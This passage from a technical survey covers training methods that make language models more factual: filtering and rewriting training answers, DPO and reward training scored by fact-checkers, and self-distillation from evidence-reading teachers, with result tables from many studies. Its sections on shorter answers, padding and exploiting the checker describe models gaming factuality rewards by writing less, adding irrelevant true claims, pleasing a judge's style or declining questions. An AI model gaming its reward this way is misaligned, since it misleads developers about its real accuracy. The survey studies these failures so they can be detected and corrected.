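FLAME assumes that a model's own answers contain only what it knows, but the model may well have made up some of their content. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to correct for this, using 3,468 Open Assistant prompts and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

Their first method, Evidence Rewrite, is the most direct test of training on verified answers. The pretrained model answers each factual prompt, then expands its answer. A second model splits the result into claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and writes a new answer using only the supported ones. The pretrained model then trains on these new answers, which contain only its own claims that passed the check.

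The second method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and uses no outside evidence. A helper model splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions, and the pretrained model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. About 79% of the claims passed. The helper then edits the failed claims out of the answer, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little remains.

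Becker and colleagues had the trained models write 500 biographies. The supported share below excludes refusals and claims that the checker could not settle.

| Training answers | Claims supported | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

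FLAME's supervised stage did not help here. It trains a model on the model's own answers, including their errors, and a 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more errors than the 70-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues used. Checking the answers before training did help, but the student also wrote fewer true claims.

Recall Rewrite changed the student's behavior the most. Judging by the supported shares, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. Much of this drop came from the student declining to write about 252 of the 500 people. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were about people on whom the ordinary model hallucinated, so most were justified. On a second test of 500 subjects from fields such as computing, finance and geography, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2% with only 55 refusals, though some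 were about well-known subjects.

The researchers also varied the share of known claims directly. They kept the prompts and the numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302) the same, but changed which claims that depend on stored knowledge stayed in the answers.

| Known claims in the training answers | Supported, biographies | Refusals, biographies | Supported, wider test | Refusals, wider test |
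|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |

Going from 0% to 50% made almost no difference to accuracy, so a half-effective filter would have helped very little in this experiment. All three students were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers contained nothing unknown learned to refuse widely. This is probably because its training refusals matched gaps in its knowledge, while the other students were also trained on confident answers about things outside their knowledge. The result is close to what Schulman predicted. However, the experiment used a single small model, and the training answers differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims at 100% and 12.6 at 0%.

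### Filtering, rewriting or admitting ignorance

Verified answers can contain facts the student doesn't know. For short questions, the easiest solution is to remove those examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that this barely reduced accuracy when training stopped early, and prevented most of the decline in accuracy when training continued. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a graded estimate of how well the model knows each answer, and uses a special token to express uncertainty about unknown ones.

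Dropping whole examples is wasteful when answers are long. Only 1,127 of the roughly 3,500 answers that Becker and colleagues processed with Recall Rewrite kept every claim intact, so a strict filter would have discarded about two-thirds of the data. It would also tend to remove the most detailed answers.

Rewriting keeps much more. The median answer, excluding those that became refusals, kept 97% of its characters. The whole process cost $43.98, or just over a cent per answer. But rewriting removes true claims whenever the student can't recall them. For example, one answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The pretrained model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times, so the helper deleted the 85% figure.

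The questions can also mislead. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the claim failed because three of them named the wrong city.

The third choice is to replace training answers the student doesn't know with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this for the unknown half of their training answers, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 training passes.

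*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) combines rewriting answers with admitting uncertainty. The pretrained model writes an answer, and a larger model compares each part with a reference. In a biography, the larger model deletes the false claims. In a mathematical solution, where each step depends on the previous one, it cuts everything from the first error onward and writes "Unsure from here." Developers can make the fine-tuned model more cautious by building the training answers from the worst of several attempts. At the most cautious setting, 87% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's statements across biographies, mathematics, medicine and code were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. However, its answers were about half as complete.

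Training a model to admit what it doesn't know can also make it refuse requests that don't call for facts. The Recall Rewrite student refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, and most of those 30 were creative writing tasks. Developers can adjust the balance between answering and declining with rewards for declining, but with supervised training alone they can adjust it only indirectly, through the examples.

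All three choices depend on which facts the student has already learned, so a developer who switches to a different pretrained model has to sort the claims again. They also exclude any new facts the developer wanted to teach. If a company fine-tunes a model on verified answers about a product released last week, a filter that keeps only facts the student has already learned will remove those answers.

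Teaching those facts takes a different approach, such as training on many varied examples or learning from a teacher that reads the evidence. The developer can also limit the damage to older knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* first trains a model briefly on known facts and saves a copy, then trains the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty when its output probabilities drift from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training, and its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15. When no new facts are needed, the developer can update only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. This taught the model the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%.

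## Training on rankings and rewards from fact-checks

Supervised training makes the student copy finished answers, which may contain facts the student doesn't know. Preference and reward training can avoid much of this problem because the checker usually scores answers that the student wrote.

### Why the student's own answers teach better habits

In the earlier example, a student has never read anything about a certain person and can only guess among 40 equally plausible birth years. If it writes ten biographies of that person and half of them state a year, nearly all of those years will be wrong. The biographies without a year will therefore tend to score higher, and the student learns to leave it out. If the student does know the year, stating it adds a true claim, so the biographies that include it tend to score higher. Nobody has to sort the facts into known and unknown first. A biography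 with a lucky guess will sometimes score higher, but across biographies of many people, wrong guesses far outnumber lucky ones.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters which model writes the answers in the preference pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs built in three ways, and each resulting model was tested on 177 questions about topics absent from the training. When Llama wrote both answers in each pair, the share of factual sentences in its test answers rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. When another model, InternLM2-7B, wrote them, the share rose only to 59.4%. It fell to 39.4% when Llama wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected ones without, and the model trained this way wrote more than twice as many sentences as the original Llama. FLAME's pilot study had found a similar result with biographies written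 with the help of reference passages.

### The reward objective and the DPO loss

Reward training tries to maximize the following quantity, averaged over the training prompts and the answers that the student writes:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)]

- *x* is a prompt, and *y* is an answer that the student has just written.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, such as the answer's factual precision.
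- *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.
- *p*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a frozen copy of the student, saved before this stage of training, gives to the same answer.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

The average of the logarithm over the student's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student and the frozen copy, so researchers call the second term the KL penalty. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the student's probabilities move away from the copy's. Without it, the student can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

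If training worked perfectly, the student would give each answer a probability proportional to *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). For example, if β = 0.1 and two biographies have precisions of 0.8 and 0.5, the difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(3), or about 20. If the frozen copy would write the worse biography nine times as often as the better one, the trained student would write the better one about twice as often as the worse. An answer whose starting probability is practically zero would remain very unlikely even after such an increase.

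Most of the recent reward training described below uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

DPO reaches the same goal without new answers during training. Rearranging the ideal solution shows that an answer's reward equals β log[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, which leaves a loss that a developer can compute from a fixed set of pairs:

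loss = −log σ(β log[*p*(*w* | *x*) / *p*₀(*w* | *x*)] − β log[*p*(*l* | *x*) / *p*₀(*l* | *x*)])

Here *w* is the preferred answer, *l* is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. At the start, the student and the frozen copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the student's probability of *w* relative to *l* rises above the frozen copy's. It depends only on this comparison, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely.

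### FactTune and the 59 unseen people

The Yo-Yo Ma experiment, which started this line of work, used a method that Tian and colleagues called FactTune. The ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set supplied 13,320 pairs, minus ties.

The source-checked version ranked the pairs by Wikipedia lookups, and the agreement version ranked them by how much 20 resampled answers agreed on each claim. For both versions, the researchers first trained the student to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then applied DPO. A parallel experiment used six questions about each of 200 medical conditions, with 150 of the conditions used for training.

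The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| FactTune, source-checked | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| FactTune, agreement | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |

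The source-checked version gained almost five correct claims per biography and lost three wrong ones, so it did more than leave claims out. The agreement version removed about as many errors but added no correct claims. This may be because agreement undervalues facts the model recalls only some of the time. If only 8 of the 20 answers name the right instrument, and no other answer is more common, the true claim scores 0.4, whereas a Wikipedia lookup would give it the full score.

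As with Llama-1, memorized verdicts cannot explain the gain, because none of the 59 test people appeared in the training. The student could have learned to pick the likelier of two candidate facts, or to pick safer kinds of facts, since "Ma is a musician" counts as much as his birth year. The claim counts don't distinguish between these explanations. Tian and colleagues observed that essentially every claim was about the right person, so the gain didn't come from digressions, but it may still have come from trivial facts about that person.

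Paid annotators counted the facts and errors in answers from the Llama-1 models, using the relevant Wikipedia articles, to test whether the student had merely learned to score well with the checker. In biographies, accuracy rose by about 26 points according to both the annotators (58% to 85%) and the checker (67% to 92%). In medical answers, it rose by 18 points according to the annotators (66% to 84%) and 27 according to the checker (53% to 81%). Most of the improvement was real, but the checker seems to have overstated it in medicine.

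The training also made sentences simpler and more direct, and one biography gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the source-checked model as less conversational than the supervised one on 31 of 40 Llama-1 questions.

Two other details limit how far the result generalizes. The sampled answers came from Llama-1, so the Llama-2 student apparently learned from an older model's answers rather than its own. The gains were also smaller on a model already trained for conversation. Source-checked FactTune cut the chat model's wrong claims from 6.41 to 4.06 per biography but raised its correct claims only from 19.03 to 19.94.

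### Crediting the right sentences and correcting the rankings

Ranking whole answers gives a noisy training signal. For example, the preferred biography of Yo-Yo Ma might correctly call him a cellist but give the wrong birth year, while the rejected one calls him a flutist but gets his birthplace right. DPO would then make the wrong year more likely and the right birthplace less likely.

Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO avoids this by giving credit sentence by sentence. An answer's log probability is the sum of its sentences' log probabilities, so they could leave some sentences out of the sum. They kept only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one, as labeled by a model called ANAH-v2. With 8,046 training questions, plain DPO brought the share of factual sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 68.4%, and masking brought it to 77.5%.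 The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 53.4% without this training.

The benefit shrank on biographies, which were not in the training data. Precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but correct claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2. When Gu and colleagues applied FactTune to the same student, precision reached 38.0%, with 15.9 correct claims per biography. Masking was therefore only slightly more precise than FactTune on this task, and it lost more correct claims.

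Gu and colleagues also found that adding new topics to the training data helped more than adding more questions about topics already there. The most useful new topics were those the student represented as similar to the test topics. Similarity should have mattered less if training taught only a general habit of caution. They suggest that correcting one topic also makes the student less likely to confuse it with similar topics.

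*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different flaw in preference data. People often prefer a confident falsehood to a plain truth, as when they choose an elaborate answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra." The paper's method, F-DPO, starts with about 80,000 existing pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or not, and the researchers switch the preferred and rejected answers when only the rejected one is factual. They also added answers with errors they had inserted on purpose, for a final set of 45,000 pairs.

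F-DPO then changes the loss for pairs with one factual and one false answer. If *m* is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss, the new loss is −log σ(β(*m* − *k*)), where *k* is a fixed margin, set to 100 in the main experiments. In ordinary DPO, the gradient shrinks as the student comes to favor the factual answer. The margin keeps the gradient near full strength for much longer.

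All seven models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, hallucinated less after F-DPO than after ordinary DPO on the same kind of data. F-DPO cut the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with noticeable errors from 42.4% to 8.4%, but made the model slightly less helpful. Most of the other models stayed as helpful or became more so. Gemma-2-2B's error rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6% with F-DPO, and to 14.2% with ordinary DPO.

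These rates warrant caution because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so a student that learned its errors would still have scored well. TruthfulQA is a more independent test because its questions about common misconceptions have fixed answers. On it, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at choosing the single true answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. F-DPO's pairs came from an existing collection rather than from each student, so it lacks the advantage of training on the student's own answers.

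### Scoring fresh answers during training

DPO pairs go out of date as the student changes. In reward training, the checker scores what the student writes now, but it has to keep running throughout the training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen and colleagues used the parallel version of VeriScore for this. The reward for a properly formatted chain of reasoning and answer is:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

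*F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ weight the last two. A badly formatted answer gets a reward of −1.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on its own most precise answers to 3,000 prompts, and then with either DPO or GRPO on about 4,000 more. For DPO, they kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%, because precise answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to be brief. The results are averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

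| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

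Xilun Chen and colleagues present the precision-and-relevance model as their main result and contrast it with DPO, which matched its precision but had a much lower win rate. The reward seems to have mattered more here than the algorithm. The DPO pairs ignored relevance, and GRPO's win rate also fell below 50% when precision was the only reward. Adding relevance raised it by 11 points.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen and colleagues tested their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, an all-or-nothing score that counts only contradictions as errors, on two Qwen3 reasoning models. They compared it with several alternatives, including GRPO with VeriScore as the reward. For Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for VeriScore, 53.4% for DPO and 60.9% for supervised training. Correct claims per biography barely changed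 (8.8 to 8.6) while total claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, so the model improved mostly by leaving out incorrect claims.

They also measured the effect on other skills more thoroughly than most. Across ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 58.7 to 58.2 with the binary reward. They stopped training once a model had lost more than 10% on any of these tests, so the scores partly reflect that rule. The reward also led students to decline more short questions.

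Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do all their searching before reward training. They have the original model answer each question eight times, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The important supported claims become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small model to estimate whether a new claim is true without looking anything up. During reward training, an answer is rewarded for the share of the checklist it covers, for not contradicting the checklist, and for a high average truth estimate across its claims. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting, and penalize excessive length.

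A fact reaches the checklist only if the original model produced it at least once in eight attempts. The method is therefore meant to make the student state more of the facts it can already produce. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the share of biography claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 61.1% to 65.0%. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%, but recall rose from 0.41 to 0.69. An answer with 64 supported claims counted as full recall. A judge model preferred the trained student's LongFact answers to the original's 98% of the time.

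Preparation took 20 hours, but developers can reuse the checklists and the small model in later runs. Scoring an answer then took two seconds, compared with almost 11 seconds for parallel versions of FActScore and VeriScore.

### Shorter and vaguer answers

A student can often raise its reward without improving its answers. With an all-or-nothing reward, the easiest way is to write less. In the earlier example, where each claim had a 95% chance of being true, cutting the answer from 23 claims to 5 would raise its chance of containing no errors from 31% to 77%.

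In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B a reward of one if every claim was supported, with small deductions for garbled or uninformative answers. In the version that scored only the final answer, the share of true claims on LongFact rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2. Multiplying the two gives a drop from about 20 true claims per answer to 11. The share of true claims doesn't reflect this loss, so a developer also has to count supported claims.

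Tong Chen and colleagues used a similar reward but lost almost no correct claims in biographies, probably partly because they kept the KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues had removed. In a separate test with β set to 0.001, their student wrote overly short answers, and raising β to 0.003 fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues instead rewarded answers for containing as many claims as the original model's. This made the answers longer, but that version was the least accurate of those they compared. The effect on mathematics also varied by student model. On the 2024 AIME, a high school competition, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 62.5% to 55.0%, while MiMo-7B's rose from 49.2% to 66.6%.

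Counting claims doesn't show whether an answer omits important ones, so the same group's *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for each question, listing the points that a good answer should cover. Training Qwen3-4B only to avoid unsupported sentences raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41%, but lowered rubric coverage from 46% to 33%. The model's win rate on creative writing prompts, which often call for unsupported sentences, fell from 21% to 11%. A reward combining support, coverage and relevance raised all three measures above the original model's, but only 27% of answers were fully supported.

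Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on the truth estimate alone. Precision on a set of Wikipedia-based questions rose from 44% to 72%, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

Vagueness is harder to detect, because a vague answer can contain many true claims. Tong Chen and colleagues found that students trained on VeriScore drifted toward general statements that were hard to get wrong. The clearest sign was Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares whole answers. It fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore, but only to 53.9 with the binary reward.

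### True claims that do not answer the question

A precision reward also encourages padding. If 18 of an answer's 24 claims are true, its precision is 75%. Adding 12 obvious true claims raises this to 83% without correcting any of the six errors. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, identifies this dilution as a way to exploit penalties on the error rate.

A student model may pad its answers with true facts that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment by Xilun Chen and colleagues, a student answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. In their results, the model rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose as the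 answers got worse, so only comparing whole answers revealed the problem.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each claim, whether true or false. A true claim scores one minus the penalty and a false one scores minus the penalty, so stating a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds the penalty. This discourages weak guesses but not true filler, which still gets nearly full credit if the penalty is small.

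A developer can also filter out irrelevant claims before computing precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) did this in an independent reproduction of five training methods, including Xilun Chen and colleagues' method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Irrelevant but supported claims appeared in 36% of the biographies by the student trained with Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward, even though that reward includes a relevance term. The reward's precision term also slightly favors longer answers because it adds one to the denominator. An answer with 8 true claims out of 10 scores 0.73, and one with 32 out of 40 scores 0.78.

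### Answers that exploit the checker

Some gains depend on the quirks of a particular checker. When Tong Chen and colleagues replaced their binary reward with a factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge, the student learned to write in styles that the judge rated highly. Testing with a different checker, or with people, can reveal such gains. Mask-DPO's gain on its main test was 28 points when measured by ANAH-v2, which had also labeled the training data, but only 6 when measured by FActScore (19.4% to 25.6%). The two checkers count different things, so exploitation of the checker doesn't explain the whole difference, but the larger number is probably a poor measure of the improvement readers would notice.

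Changing only the model that runs the checker is a weaker test. Xilun Chen and colleagues ran the checker with different models when evaluating their student than they had in training, but kept VeriScore's procedure, which credits supported claims even if they are irrelevant. They did not have people check the answers.

The scoring formula can be exploited too. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct short answers and gives partial credit for supported facts in the reasoning behind wrong ones. The results on two 7-billion-parameter models were small and mixed. On SimpleQA, excluding questions the model declined, one model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 4.6% and the other's fell from 5.2% to 4.6%. Amatya and colleagues tested a released KnowRL model and found that it declined most of the questions, which raised its score without any more correct answers. Reporting correct,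 wrong and declined answers separately would have made this obvious.

Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods and compared the results on four common tests. None was significantly better than the original model, except in two cases on long answers. The student trained with Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA. That run used only a tenth of the original training steps and updated a small set of added weights, so it doesn't show what the full method would achieve. The comparison left out FactTune, Mask-DPO, F-DPO, the binary reward and the checklist method.

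## Learning from a teacher that reads the evidence

Preference and reward training mostly work with answers that the student already writes, so they rarely teach it new facts. To teach it a little-known violinist's birth year, a developer has to supply outside information, such as passages from a source lookup. One way is to let a copy of the model read those passages during training and have the student imitate the copy.

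In FLAME's pilot study, students became less accurate after learning to imitate biographies written with the help of passages, but they were tested on people other than those in the training biographies. Most of the experiments below instead test students on documents used in training, so they measure whether a student can absorb new facts.

### One model in two roles

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) sets out the general method, context distillation. The teacher and the student start with the same weights, but the teacher's prompt contains extra text. Training adjusts the student until it gives the teacher's answer without that text. The teacher is better only because of the extra text, whereas in Hinton's version of distillation it is better because it is larger.

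The extra text in their main experiments consisted of instructions, examples and worked steps, not documents. On ten language tasks, their 11-billion-parameter teacher scored 43.4 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers when given the instructions and examples, and 9.0 without them. The trained student scored 34.7 without them, while processing one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

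An instruction applies to every input in a task, but a fact such as a birth year matters for only a few questions. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to documents. A language model writes varied questions about a document and answers them. The teacher then reads the document, question and answer, while the student reads only the question and answer. At each point in the answer, the student learns to match the teacher's prediction of the next token.

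They tested this on about 200 documents from each of four sources: Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. The closed-book student could match a model that looked up passages as it answered. Lookup was harder to match on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Even there, the trained student did better than the original model when both could look things up.

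### Copying probabilities instead of words

Ordinary supervised training also penalizes true alternatives, such as "musician" in place of "cellist". Context distillation can avoid this by giving the student the teacher's whole list of probabilities. If *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *p*(*v*) is the student's, the loss at each position is the forward KL divergence:

forward KL = Σ *q*(*v*) log[*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)]

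The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, so if the teacher gives "musician" a fair share of the probability, the student learns to do the same. Where the document doesn't change the prediction, the two models' predictions match and the loss is zero. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that this makes learning more efficient and disturbs older knowledge less than training on single correct tokens. The method also tolerates some mistakes in the practice answers, since the student copies the teacher's prediction at each point rather than the word that follows.

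Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL divergence, Σ *p*(*v*) log[*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)], which has the same form as the KL penalty in reward training. Suppose the next token names Ma's instrument:

| | Cello | Flute | Anything else (treated as one token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the evidence | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Student, without it | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The forward KL is 0.85, mostly because the student gives "cello" too little probability. The reverse KL is 1.46, mostly because the student gives "flute" too much. Forward KL therefore penalizes a student most for giving too little probability to answers that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL for giving too much to answers that are unlikely under the teacher. If the student can't match the teacher exactly, forward KL tends to make it spread its probability over all the teacher's options, while reverse KL tends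 to make it concentrate on a few.

Neither loss measures whether the teacher is right, so the student also learns the teacher's errors. A student that copies the teacher's confidence without learning the underlying fact becomes overconfident.

### Practicing on the teacher's text or the student's

In the simplest form of context distillation, which is off-policy, the student trains on fixed text that the teacher wrote. But once deployed, the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the training answers, and the teacher, which reads the evidence, supplies its next-token probabilities at every point in them.

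Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared off-policy and on-policy training in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, using Qwen3-4B and 1,129 questions about a cyclone that happened after the model's training data ended. Off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens as on-policy training, but on-policy training eventually reached higher accuracy.

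On-policy training is slow because the student, which doesn't see the evidence, soon starts writing generic text. One question was about the marketing team of a fictional company. After the words "Marketing team is", the teacher would have discussed the team's leadership, which its evidence described, but the student began a generic description. From then on, the teacher's predictions mostly match the student's, so they provide little correction. In chemistry answers, the average disagreement beyond the 512th token was about one-seventeenth of its size near the start.

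Speculative Self-Distillation combines the two approaches. The student writes each token unless the two models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, in which case the teacher writes it. The student still learns from the teacher's probabilities at every position. In one set of runs, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1–5% by the end. Across questions about the fictional company, the cyclone and chemistry, the method came within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy of on-policy training or slightly exceeded it, using 38–69% fewer training tokens.

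A separate test without training suggests why so few interventions are enough. When the teacher wrote only 16% of the tokens in each chemistry answer, accuracy rose from 13% to 74%, compared with 80% when it wrote all of them.

Talaei and colleagues also compared the trained student with retrieval on 507 multiple-choice chemistry questions. For retrieval, a search program added four solved training questions to the untrained model's prompt. One version searched with BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The other compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning.

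| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, closed-book | 49.9% | 2,864 |
| Untrained, four examples found by BM25 | 65.9% | 2,045 |
| Untrained, four examples found by meaning | 61.3% | 2,146 |
| Trained, closed-book | 66.3% | 508 |

Talaei and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that training is generally better than retrieval, because the search returned solved questions, not source documents. The teacher's prompt contained the question and the correct answer rather than source documents, so the experiment is closer to training on verified answers than to learning from a reference work. They also chose their training settings using the same 507 questions, so the trained model's score is probably somewhat too high.

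Some of the improvement in the training curves comes from the model learning to finish its answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the untrained model scored only 12.8%, because answers that ran out of space counted as wrong. Learning chemistry also did not make a model more truthful in general. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 47.9% to 44.7%, although the on-policy and off-policy versions fell further.

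### A memory trained on Wikipedia lookups

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, used retrieval to produce the training data and left the language model itself unchanged. Their method, ResMem, trains a separate network, the memory, to correct the predictions of a frozen 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It works in four steps:

1. For each stretch of text from English Wikipedia, BM25 finds related passages.
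2. The Mistral model reads the passages and then the stretch of text. At every position, a program saves the 64 most probable next tokens and their probabilities.
3. The same model reads the text without the passages. The memory takes one of the model's internal vectors and calculates an adjustment to the score of every token in the vocabulary.
4. Training changes the memory so that the adjusted predictions match both the saved probabilities and the word that actually comes next.

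After training, the developer no longer needs the passages or the search program. The final score for a token *v* is *b*(*v*) + γ*m*(*v*), where *b*(*v*) is the model's own score and *m*(*v*) is the memory's adjustment. The developer chooses γ, which controls how strongly the memory can change an answer. The software then converts the scores into probabilities.

Saving only 64 probabilities per position keeps storage manageable but rules out reverse KL as the loss. Tokens outside the saved list count as having zero probability, while the student gives every token some probability, so reverse KL would be infinite. Han and colleagues therefore used forward KL.

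The loss applies to the combined prediction of the memory and the frozen model, so the memory gets no training signal where that prediction already matches the target, and it learns only what the frozen model lacks. An earlier design, MLP Memory, trains its memory alone and mixes the two predictions afterward. MLP Memory's teacher is also much more confident, putting at least 95% of the probability on one token at 87% of positions. ResMem's teacher does this at 24% of positions, close to the original model's 22%, so it keeps most of that model's uncertainty.

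Han and colleagues tested ResMem on 38,627 questions from five collections. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Unaided model | BM25 passages at answer time | ResMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain (three collections) | 38.51 | 31.87 | 39.73 |
| Less popular subjects (PopQA) | 25.15 | 25.86 | 26.91 |
| Several facts combined (HotpotQA) | 23.47 | 26.27 | 26.29 |
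| Average of the five collections | 32.83 | 29.55 | 34.48 |

ResMem beat the unaided model on every collection, but by only 1.65 points on average. For these scores, Han and colleagues chose γ separately for each collection. In another analysis, they used γ = 0.3 for all collections and counted how individual answers changed. ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.84 percentage points in exact answers. MLP Memory corrected 633 and made 482 wrong.

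The unaided model got about 27,000 questions wrong and 11,600 right, so ResMem fixed roughly 2.6% of its errors and broke 3.3% of its correct answers. Accuracy still rose because the model had more wrong answers than right ones. On a model that was already right most of the time, the same two rates would lower accuracy.

The comparison with retrieval is weak because the model did worse on open-domain questions with BM25 passages than without them. Some of this drop may reflect how the model worded its answers, since the passages made the reference answers more probable even as the F1 score fell. The retrieval version could also write up to 64 tokens, compared with 12 for the others, and extra words lower F1. Retrieval would probably be a stronger competitor with a better search program or a model that reads passages well.

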